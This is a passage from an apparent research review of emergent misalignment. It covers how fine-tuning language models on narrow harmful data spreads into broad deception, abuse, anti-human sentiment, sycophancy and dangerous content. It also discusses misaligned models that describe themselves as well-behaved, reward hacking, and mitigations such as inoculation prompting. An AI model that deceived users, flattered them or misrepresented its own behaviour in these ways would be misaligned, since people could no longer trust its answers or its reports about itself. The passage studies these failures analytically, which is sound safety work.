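Principal component analysis gives a more direct measure of how closely the behaviours move together. It finds the combination of behaviours that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the best combination for what remains, and so on. If these components account for shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ of the variation, the effective number of dimensions is

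$$D=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

This measure is 1 if all eight behaviours rise and fall together and 8 if they vary independently. The team found 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the behaviour labels. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variation, which would imply a correlation of about 0.74 if every pair of behaviours were equally correlated. Deception dominated the second component (9.8%) and CBRN the third (4.1%).

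| Behaviour | Mean shift, harmful data | Mean shift, controls | Rank correlation with average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.92 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.90 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.74 |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.65 |
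| CBRN | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.59 |

The correlations in the last column are a little too high, because each behaviour is part of the average it is compared with.

These numbers are weaker evidence for one shared cause than they look, because the team first subtracted each dataset's average profile from the profiles of the models trained on it. This removes any tendency for different datasets to raise different behaviours, and what remains is mostly how strongly each model responds to training. Suppose a dataset raises deception and flattery through two unrelated mechanisms, and model A learns twice as much from it as model B. Both behaviours might then rise by 0.4 in A and by 0.2 in B. Subtracting the averages leaves A at +0.1 on both and B at −0.1 on both, so the two behaviours correlate perfectly even though they have no common mechanism.

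The 1.63 figure therefore shows that a model that changes a lot in one behaviour tends to change a lot in most of them. The persona account requires a more specific pattern, in which the fine-tuning runs that make a given model more deceptive also make it more abusive and more biased. An analysis of the same 104 models could test this by subtracting each model's average instead and comparing that model's 13 fine-tuned versions with one another.

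Comparisons between separately trained models have a similar weakness. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that one component accounted for 60.2% of the variation. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and self-preservation was the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the component. But a developer that trains carefully against one kind of misbehaviour probably trains against many others, and this alone would produce such a component.

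### The traits that stand apart

Strategic deception was the behaviour most closely tied to the common factor in that comparison, with a loading of 0.963, whereas in EMERGE deception is separate from the other behaviours. The two tests probably don't measure the same thing. The EMERGE prompts come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to deny a fact it knows or has just been told. In *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) object that MASK relies on role-play and so blurs the line between deceiving and following instructions. The original models already counted as deceptive on 40–70% of the prompts, which supports this objection. If the score partly measures obedience, we would expect it to change separately from malice.

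Judging errors may also make deception and CBRN look more independent than they are. The researchers compared both judges with a human annotator using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges averaged about 0.6 across all behaviours, but they scored only 0.44 and 0.36 on deception, and both scored 0.30 on CBRN. These estimates are rough because they rest on about 22 answers per behaviour. CBRN also looks more independent because its shifts were so small that there was little variation to correlate with other behaviours.

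Fine-tuning changed one part of sycophancy in these models without clearly changing another. The shift was 0.248 on questions about political opinions but 0.005 on a test of whether the model abandons an answer when the user asks "Are you sure?". The second estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.126 to 0.033, but even the top of that range is far below the shift on political questions. We use the word "sycophancy" for both behaviors, and a person who flatters our opinions may well give way under pressure too.

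In EMERGE, malice and willingness to help with harmful requests, which Betley and colleagues contrasted, are not generally separate. Dangerous content, which measures that willingness, had a correlation of 0.80 with the average shift. How closely the two are linked depends on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, anti-human sentiment rose by 0.241 and dangerous content by only 0.083, while in Ministral-3-14B, dangerous content rose by 0.643 and anti-human sentiment by 0.462.

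### Why some models hardly change

The average shift ranged from 0.565 to 0.001, with no clear relation to size.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Anti-human sentiment | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.462 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.083 |
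| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.254 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its large shift may reflect lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability but shifted far less, which suggests lost ability isn't the main reason for the differences. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by 0.425, and no other behaviour rose by more than 0.066. If the deception score can be trusted, this is the study's clearest case of one trait changing almost on its own.

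Qwen3.8-27B gave misaligned answers 13.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 13.7% afterwards. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's unusual architecture may have limited the LoRA adapter's reach. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention to pass information between tokens. The other 48 use a state-space mechanism, which the adapter did not change. The adapter did change the feed-forward block in all 64 layers.

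Limited reach seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since Soligo and colleagues misaligned an older Qwen model with rank-1 adapters on nine layers. Whatever the reason, the training seems to have had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, even on the behaviours it was meant to teach. Two of the datasets, made up of hallucinated and sycophantic replies, teach behaviours that EMERGE measures directly. Qwen3-32B shifted by 0.930 and 0.535 in the behaviour it was trained on, while Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 0.000 and −0.001. Gemma-4-31B also learned very little from these two datasets (0.010 and 0.053). The Qwen3.8-27B result is not evidence that the model's traits are independent, because we can't measure how far a narrow behaviour spreads in a model that hasn't learned it.

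Adding an adapter to the state-space components or raising the learning rate would help show whether Qwen3.8-27B resists this kind of training or received too little of it. The team trained every model once per dataset with the same settings, so they can't tell which is true, and the differences between models could vary from run to run.

### Do misaligned models describe themselves as they behave?

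If fine-tuning gives a model a new character, its description of itself should change along with its behaviour. There is some evidence that this happens. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models until they were misaligned and then realigned them, and the models' ratings of themselves changed with their behaviour.

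Weckauff and colleagues then found that this depends on the training data. They gave their six fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 350 questions on stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, ten times each, and kept the most harmful answer to each. They also showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

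The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. The models trained on security and legal advice were just as harmful, at 97% and 92%, but chose the well-behaved description every time. So did the insecure-code model, which gave harmful answers to 65% of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply. Its medical version, for instance, chose the misaligned description 76% of the time, and its legal version chose the well-behaved one 86% of the time.

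A further test shows that the split doesn't depend on how those descriptions were worded. The researchers paired each harmful answer a model had given with a harmless one, and each harmless answer with a harmful one. The original Qwen wrote these alternatives in a similar length and style. The researchers then asked the model which answer in each pair it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time, but its own harmful ones only 14% of the time.

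This may also explain a result in *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post which reports that misaligned models' accuracy falls to about 50% when they are asked to recognise their own outputs. The insecure-code model identifies 97% of its harmless answers as its own but only 14% of its harmful ones, which would average about 56% over equal numbers of each. A score near 50% could therefore come from a consistent difference between the two kinds of answer rather than from guessing.

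A single villainous persona could still explain why some models rate themselves well, since a deceitful character would naturally claim to be well behaved. That explanation would also have to account for why training on legal advice produces a persona that lies about itself while training on financial advice produces one that admits its bad behavior. Weckauff and colleagues could not identify what in the data makes the difference. Their activation measurements also suggest that the traits are only loosely linked. In every model, the direction that separates harmful from harmless answers was almost at right angles to the one that separates bad self-ratings from good ones. Some of the angle is due to the directions coming from different tasks, but a detector trained on one also failed to work reliably on the other.

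A model's self-description can also change while its behavior stays nearly the same. The researchers trained some models to claim consciousness before training them on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers about as often.

However, the three models that always chose the well-behaved description rated themselves at 0.28–0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their self-ratings moved in the same direction as their behaviour, but not far enough to change which of the two descriptions they chose.

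### How much depends on the judge?

All these results rely on language models as judges. Gupta and colleagues re-scored one set of answers with different judge models, ways of combining scores, and rules for answers that fall exactly on the threshold. The share of answers scored as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also point out that many judge prompts contain leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful".

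That range comes from taking a single number from the judge's output. EMERGE and Betley and colleagues both weight the possible scores by probability and average them, which should be steadier. When EMERGE tried 15 combinations of thresholds for coherence and misalignment, the ranking of the eight models barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.976 with the original order. The choice of judge and threshold therefore makes it hard to compare rates between studies, but matters much less when comparing models within EMERGE. A judge that is too strict with every model also wouldn't make traits appear to change together.

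Gupta and colleagues point out that traits could also appear linked if fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities, because a less capable model could do worse on every behaviour at once. In EMERGE, however, the models trained on harmful data lost only 1.4 percentage points of ability on average, while their controls gained 0.1. Changes in ability were only weakly correlated with shifts in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination (−0.04 to −0.27). Lost ability can explain some of the change in individual models but not the overall pattern.

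The other problem is that harmless but unusual data can have similar effects. After the group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic tastes, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. After fine-tuning on answers with scatological themes, the rate was 4.52%. These rates are close to the 6% that GPT-4o reached on the 48 pre-registered questions after training on insecure code. The models differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it means that a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that harmful training content was responsible. The EMERGE controls rule out ordinary good replies as a cause, but the unusualness of the training data remains a possible one.

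### Reply length and repeated re-alignment

Even a superficial feature, such as the length of the training replies, can change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At first, the model recovered within about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. The quick recovery resembles the re-alignment that Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o.

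The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggests. Their evidence is much more about recovery than about misalignment itself, which the risky advice produced before and after the correction. They also used only eight test questions and mainly one dataset.

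The traits could also change together because of a shared writing style, without any shared malice. Long, careful answers could improve a model's scores on many behaviours at once, while short, blunt ones could worsen them. Training the EMERGE controls on the same prompts doesn't ensure that their replies are the same length as the harmful ones. If the researchers repeated the component analysis on models trained with replies of equal length, a drop in the first component's 77.5% share would show how much of the link comes from style.

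## What else could explain why the traits change together?

Writing style is one of several rival explanations. The traits might also change together because they appear together in human text, because fine-tuning undoes earlier safety training, or because it makes the characters a model can play less distinct.

### Inference from text

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text by many kinds of writer and character. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies users see. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) predicts that training on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who puts vulnerabilities into code without being asked is less likely to be an ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, so a model trained on such code should become more malicious elsewhere.

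In its strictest form, this account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating:

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;P(\text{data}\mid\text{character})\,P(\text{character}).$$

Suppose the starting probabilities are 99% for a helpful assistant, 0.8% for a careless one and 0.2% for a malicious one, and that the careless and malicious ones are equally likely to write insecure code. Thousands of insecure examples practically rule out the helpful assistant but don't change the 4 to 1 ratio between the other two, so the probabilities end up at about 80% careless and 20% malicious. A modest rate of misaligned answers is therefore compatible with overwhelming evidence against the helpful assistant.

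Shared representations alone don't let us predict which traits will change together, but on this account they should be the ones that go together in writers, harmful or not. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and also gave the number of US states as 38, as a 19th-century writer might. Training a model on statements about a character should also change its behaviour. Berglund and others (2023), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

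Marks and colleagues consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong, and one of their own observations is hard to reconcile with it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic, continue a user's message that offered one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. When heads meant a task the model prefers and tails meant a harmful one, it continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across similar prompts, the pretrained model usually gave each outcome a probability near 50%. Evidence about the Assistant's character is no reason to expect coins to land in its favour. Training on the Assistant's replies seems to have changed the model's predictions for the user's text too, as we would expect if the same weights produce both.

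### Inoculation prompting

If training works through what a reply implies about its author, changing the context of the reply should change what the model learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by training models with a system prompt designed to elicit an unwanted trait, then removing the prompt after training. In a simple case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model almost never used Spanish on new prompts, but still often wrote in capitals.

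They then trained three models on each of three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic tastes. They collected 100 answers from each model to each of eight questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training removed almost all the misalignment in each case, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

On insecure code, a prompt describing subtle errors in the code also worked, but a closely matched prompt that did not mention the errors failed. Tan and colleagues regard the educational requests in the original insecure-code experiments as another form of inoculation.

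Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found similar effects in four other settings, including reward hacking and toxic replies to Reddit posts. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour worked much less well. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts produced reward hacking in the untrained base model, but they still reduced the hacking it learned.

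Some of the results don't fit well with an account based on character. One prompt meant to reduce sycophancy told the model to behave as if the user's answer was right. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective, though the two versions imply nearly the same thing about the assistant. Prompts that asked for praise made the trained model praise users less, but mostly did not stop it from agreeing with their mistakes. This is another case where two behaviours that we call sycophancy did not change together.

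Inoculation should also work if the traits share a direction. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training reply less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model everywhere. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, a less surprising reply means a smaller gap between the model's prediction and that reply, and therefore a smaller update. If the prompt already moves the activations towards malice, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce that shift, just as in preventative steering. The success of inoculation therefore doesn't favour inference from text over shared directions.

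Another experiment by Tan and colleagues is more informative because they created the association first. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish, using one of these prompts as the inoculation. "You are Bob" blocked Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" had only a weak effect on capitals. Associations learned from text can therefore affect which traits a model picks up later. But the two associations had unequal effects even though the model learned them in the same way, so something besides the association must matter.

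An inoculated model may still have the trait. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring the broad misalignment back, and Dubiński and colleagues report that several apparent fixes, including inoculation, can leave misalignment in some contexts. Averaging across contexts can therefore hide a link between traits. If training on bad code made a model deceitful in one context out of twenty, its average deceit score would barely change, and the two behaviours would look unrelated despite a strong link in that context.

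### Openly evil data

If the model learns a character, training on replies that reveal more about that character should have wider effects. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions on each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance) as an evil assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct either on these answers or on ordinary incorrect advice.

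Fine-tuning on evil answers produced far more misalignment than fine-tuning on incorrect advice, which produced almost none. A loss of ability can't explain the stronger effect of the evil answers, because they left MMLU scores nearly unchanged while incorrect advice lowered them. When models were fine-tuned on sycophantic or hallucinated answers from one subject, those traits also spread to the other subjects, where they were more pronounced than evil was.

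However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of character. GPT-5 was instructed to show overt malice and focus on causing suffering, so its answers contain much more harm than the incorrect advice does, and we would expect them to have a larger effect under any explanation. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also depends on a strict measure, which counts only answers that show clear intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. Soligo and colleagues used a broader measure and found far more misalignment after training on bad medical advice. A fairer test would keep the harm in each answer the same and vary only whether the wording reveals the author's intent.

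Su and colleagues also found that answers were more evil when activations lay further along the evil persona vector, but they call this evidence correlational.

### What text explains, and what it leaves open

Inference from text partly complements shared representations as an explanation, because correlations in the text don't by themselves explain why a gradient step on one trait moves another. Marks and colleagues appeal to an inductive bias. Pretraining has already produced machinery for simulating characters, and they expect training to adapt it instead of building something new, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs. This is simplicity bias acting on shared weights. On this combined view, one update moves everything in a shared direction because of shared weights and simplicity bias, and correlations in the text determine what that direction contains.

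The two explanations make different predictions when the training method changes but the text stays the same. A set of insecure code examples provides the same evidence about its author whatever the adapter's rank, yet Drake and Eberstadt saw much less misalignment from such code when the rank was higher. If training changes only the model's estimate of one author's character, it is also hard to explain why misaligned answers are concentrated on prompts close to the training data.

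A more direct test would vary how often two traits occur together in the pretraining text. Researchers could generate three sets of stories in which half the characters are cruel and half are liars. The share of cruel characters who lie would be 90% in the first set, 50% in the second (making the traits independent), and 10% in the third. The researchers would pretrain a small model on each set, fine-tune it on cruel replies that reveal nothing about honesty, and then measure how often it lies.

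If the link comes only from text, the rate of lying should rise from 50% towards 90% in the first model, stay at 50% in the second, and fall towards 10% in the third. A reliable change in the second model would mean that something other than the text links the traits. Repeating the fine-tuning with adapters of different ranks would show how much the training method alone can strengthen or weaken the link.

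The stories would need careful design. Even if cruelty and lying are independent in them, the word "bad" might describe both, and this could be enough to connect the two traits inside the model. Arbitrary traits, such as short sentences and a fondness for owls, would avoid this problem but would tell us less about malice.

Existing work comes close to this experiment. Tan and colleagues used fine-tuning to create associations with Alice and Bob. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and others (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. These additions change how common a behaviour is in the text, but not which traits occur together.

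### Erosion of safety training

Chat training improves many behaviours at once, so if fine-tuning on insecure code erodes that training, many traits could get worse together even if nothing pushes the model towards a villainous character. Giordani (2025) argues for this view in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code.

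In one test, the chat model gave a low probability to a reply in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the pretrained and insecure-code models gave it similarly high probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the chat model strongly favoured continuations such as "help". The other two spread their predictions more widely, including to "control" and "erase". Giordani interprets the insecure-code model's results as a return to the pretrained model's behaviour.

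He also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the educational version, which has identical replies. After he subtracted the mean, gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. He takes this as a sign that the two datasets push training in different and possibly opposing directions, but he doesn't claim it proves erosion.

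Subtracting a mean can create this opposition. The gradients $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, $(10,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which have a cosine of −1. If Giordani subtracted the mean of both datasets combined, as the pattern suggests, his result shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, but not that training on them has opposite effects. Nadaf's first-step measurements on a related model suggest that the effects are mostly shared.

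If fine-tuning returns a model to its pretrained state, the fine-tuned and pretrained models should behave badly on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues compared their harmlessness scores question by question and found an average correlation of only about 0.3, which explains about 9% of the variation. On 320 questions about harm, all seven fine-tuned models also had typical scores that differed significantly from the pretrained model's. Some of the old behaviour may return, but reversion explains little about which questions the fine-tuned models answer badly.

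Their other results give erosion more support. They fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Good answers shouldn't suggest a malicious author, so the misalignment they caused is easier to explain as damage to earlier training.

Fine-tuning on secure code can cause similar damage. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that it lowered the alignment score of Qwen3-235B from 93.1 to 82.1, about a third of the drop caused by insecure code, and made the model's answers much less coherent. It did not lower GPT-4o's score at all, so the importance of this kind of damage varies greatly between models.

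Erosion of safety training can't be the whole cause, because fine-tuning made a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as misaligned as the version with it. But the version without it had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have weakened that character. Zhang and colleagues also point out that Betley and colleagues saw signs of emergent misalignment in a model with no chat training.

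Even where erosion occurs, we still need shared representations to explain why it spreads. Training on code could hardly undo good behaviour on other subjects unless the two had something in common. Giordani himself identifies a direction in activation space that both insecure code and harmful answers activate. His account is therefore mainly about whether the model broadly loses a good character or gains a bad one, and much less about why the traits are linked.

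### Blurred characters

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent distinct, consistent characters. They call this damage persona-model collapse. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models before fine-tuning, after training on secure code and after training on insecure code. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. As each character, it answered 30 questions about moral values ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

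For character $p$ and question $q$, let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation over the ten repetitions. Costa and Vicente calculate

$$S=\operatorname{mean}_q\big[\operatorname{SD}_p(\mu_{pq})\big],\qquad R=\frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}.$$

Susceptibility, $S$, measures how much answers differ between characters, and robustness, $R$, measures how consistently a character gives the same answer. After training on insecure code, susceptibility rose by an average of 70% and robustness fell by 75%. GPT-4o also gave far more extreme answers.

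| GPT-4o | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ratings, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Extreme ratings, personality questionnaire | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Cases where one character's ratings differed by 4 points or more (of 3,000) | 0 | 2 | 109 |

A general loss of ability doesn't explain these changes. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on MMLU after training on insecure code. GPT-4o also made no mistakes when it had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the same format as the questionnaire.

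It is less clear whether the changes amount to a collapse. Higher susceptibility means that the characters' average answers are further apart. If two characters used to answer 2 and 3 and now answer 0 and 5, the standard deviation between them rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The model still distinguishes them, but more crudely. The fall in robustness is a better sign of collapse, but secure code caused most of that too, with an average fall of 60%.

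Robustness may be a product of chat training. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the two measures, found that a model's family explained 96% of the variation in robustness, while size had no systematic effect. The study suggests chat training is the likely reason. If so, some of what Costa and Vicente call collapse could be erosion.

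The evidence from activations is weak. Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the effective number of dimensions over which they varied, using the same formula that gave 1.63 for EMERGE's behaviours. At the final layer, training on insecure code reduced this number by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point. There was only one training run for each type of code.

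Collapse also doesn't explain why the traits that appear are harmful. A model that confuses its characters should become less consistent, but it's not obvious why it should praise Nazis. In the two models that Costa and Vicente trained on bad advice, susceptibility rose more when alignment fell more, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.96, though each correlation is based on only four datasets.

### A change of role

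Fine-tuning might instead leave each character as it was and change only which one the model plays. If a model plays role $r$ with probability $P(r)$, then

$$P(\text{behaviour})=\sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{behaviour}\mid r).$$

Suppose a villain praises crime in 80% of its answers and lies in 60%, while the usual assistant does neither. If fine-tuning raises the probability that the model plays the villain from 0 to 25%, the model will praise crime in 20% of its answers and lie in 15%. The two behaviours rise together although neither role has changed. With only one villain, they would always rise in the same ratio, whatever the training data. There would therefore have to be several bad roles to explain the different patterns of misbehaviour that Wang and colleagues found after different kinds of training.

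If only the model's choice of role changes, it should play an assigned character, such as the tour guide, just as it did before. Costa and Vicente's results count against this explanation, because the assigned characters' answers changed too. But the model may play these characters through the Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that one character acts out another and distorts it. A malicious Assistant could then distort every character it plays, even if the model's representations of those characters were intact.

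Costa and Vicente also compared the fine-tuned assistants with the original models playing toxic characters. Most of the insecure-code models rated all the moral values highly when they weren't asked to play a particular character, while the original models playing toxic characters gave care and fairness low ratings. This suggests that fine-tuning did not simply select one of these characters, although a deceitful character might also claim to value everything.

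One suggested way to separate a change of role from collapse is to fine-tune the model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the assistant still becomes harmful, and characters left out of the questionnaire training also stay intact, a change of role is enough to cause misalignment. If the assistant does not become harmful, the result will be harder to interpret, because keeping the characters intact might also prevent the model from learning the harmful behaviour.

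## What follows from the cause being training and not biology?

In people, antisocial traits tend to go together. Someone who manipulates colleagues is more likely than average to be callous and vengeful too. The human pattern has causes that networks lack, so we need some other reason to expect that a model that deceives users will also be cruel, or that training it to be honest will make it kinder.

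### Where human trait correlations come from

Behaviour geneticists often compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute to it. If one twin's aggression also predicts the other twin's dishonesty better in identical pairs, genes probably contribute to the link between the two traits. *Genetic Influences on the Covariance and Genetic Correlations* cites a meta-analysis of more than 17,000 human traits, in which the average heritability, or share of the variation between people that genes account for, was 49%. Most of the rest came from measurement error and from experiences that twins don't share, while their shared family environment usually made little difference.

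Genes can link two traits in several ways. One gene may affect both traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Children also tend to inherit genes that lie close together on a chromosome together. And assortative mating, in which people tend to choose partners who resemble them, can link traits that have no genes in common. If clever people tend to have children with tall people, their children will tend to inherit genes for both traits. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* found such a tendency in 2,936 families, where the correlation between IQ and a partner's height was 0.18 for women's IQ and 0.11 for men's.

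The effect can be large. According to *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder*, a few generations of such mating could explain many of the genetic correlations found between depression and other psychiatric disorders. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* reports a typical correlation of 0.13–0.14 between partners' mental health, whether the researchers compared the same condition or different ones.

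The environment can link traits as well, for example if a harsh childhood makes someone both distrustful and aggressive. *Quantifying the relative importance of genetics and environment* gives the standard formula for combining the two sources:

$$r_p = r_g\sqrt{h_1^2h_2^2}+r_e\sqrt{(1-h_1^2)(1-h_2^2)}.$$

Here $r_p$ is the correlation between the traits, $h_1^2$ and $h_2^2$ are their heritabilities, $r_g$ is the correlation between their genetic influences, and $r_e$ is the correlation between everything else that influences them. If both heritabilities are 0.4, the genetic correlation is 0.5 and the environmental correlation is 0.1, then

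$$r_p = 0.5\times0.4+0.1\times0.6=0.26.$$

Genes produce 0.20 of this 0.26, or about three-quarters of the correlation, although they account for only 40% of the variation in each trait.

### The dark factor of personality

Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits*, measured how closely antisocial traits go together. They gave 1,676 adults in Germany questionnaires on 16 traits, including greed, spitefulness, sadism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). They used the answers to estimate a "dark factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own advantage at other people's expense and to justify doing so. They then re-estimated the factor from each of the 63,002 possible combinations of two to eleven traits. The median correlation with the original estimate was 0.96. For combinations of six or more traits, 99% of the correlations were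 above 0.93. The estimate therefore depends very little on which of these traits are measured, as long as enough of them are included.

The smaller sets reuse answers from the full set, which makes high correlations likely. All the answers are self-reports. The method splits each answer into a general part, a part specific to the trait and a remainder. *Measuring the dark triad* notes that this kind of model often fits the data best, but that psychometricians still debate its use. A general factor summarises correlations without identifying their cause.

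### The argument from different causes

The correlation of 0.26 in the example depends on heritabilities and on genetic and environmental correlations. Networks have none of these, so the example gives us no reason to expect a correlation of 0.26 in a network, or even a positive one. This is a good objection to using human correlations as evidence about a model.

A model's traits can be correlated even though it has no genes. If we set both heritabilities to zero, the formula reduces to $r_p=r_e$, meaning the phenotypic correlation equals the environmental one. Since $r_e$ can be anything from −1 to 1, we can't predict the correlation from the formula alone. For a network, the "environment" is its training, which can link traits very strongly.

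The usual reply is that different causes can produce the same pattern. Parameter sharing resembles pleiotropy, since one weight can affect many behaviours just as one gene can affect many traits. Developers who train against several kinds of misbehaviour at once can link behaviours that depend on entirely different weights, much as assortative mating can link traits that depend on different genes. The common factor in *Pressure Reveals Character* could have arisen this way. It also correlated at 0.72 with general capability across the 19 models with capability scores, so about half of its variation could reflect how capable the models are.

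These analogies show only that a network could have the human pattern. A gene with several effects can raise one trait and lower another, and so can a weight, so the analogy with pleiotropy would also fit a network in which honesty went with cruelty. To support the reply, researchers have to show that traits closely linked in people are also closely linked in networks, and that traits loosely linked in people are loosely linked in networks too.

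### Correlations across people and across training runs

A correlation between deceit and cruelty means different things depending on what the researchers compare.

| Compared | What varies | Meaning of a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| People | Genes, upbringing, experience | More deceitful people tend to be crueller |
| Separately developed models | Developer, data, size | More deceitful models tend to be crueller |
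| Fine-tuned versions of one model | Fine-tuning data, random seed | Training that increases deceit tends to increase cruelty |
| Checkpoints from one run | Amount of training | Deceit and cruelty rise or fall at the same stages |
| Prompts to one model | Subject, wording | Prompts that bring out deceit tend to bring out cruelty |

The dark factor is inferred from correlations across people, which don't show how changing one trait in a person would affect the others. If assortative mating were the only link between cruelty and deceit, teaching someone to lie wouldn't necessarily make them crueller. Fine-tuning experiments test for such effects in models by changing one behaviour and measuring the others.

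Two traits can be negatively correlated among versions of the same model but positively correlated across models. Suppose two fine-tuned versions of model A score 0.6 and 0.8 for deceit and 0.8 and 0.6 for cruelty, while two versions of model B score 0.1 and 0.3 for deceit and 0.3 and 0.1 for cruelty. Within each model, the more deceitful version is less cruel, a correlation of −1. Across all four versions, the correlation is +0.72 because model A is worse on both traits. The positive figure would mislead someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning model A to be less deceitful will also make it less cruel.

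The common factor in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* mostly reflects differences between base models, so it is closer to a correlation between traits across people than to a measure of how traits change together within one model.

### Is the human pattern present?

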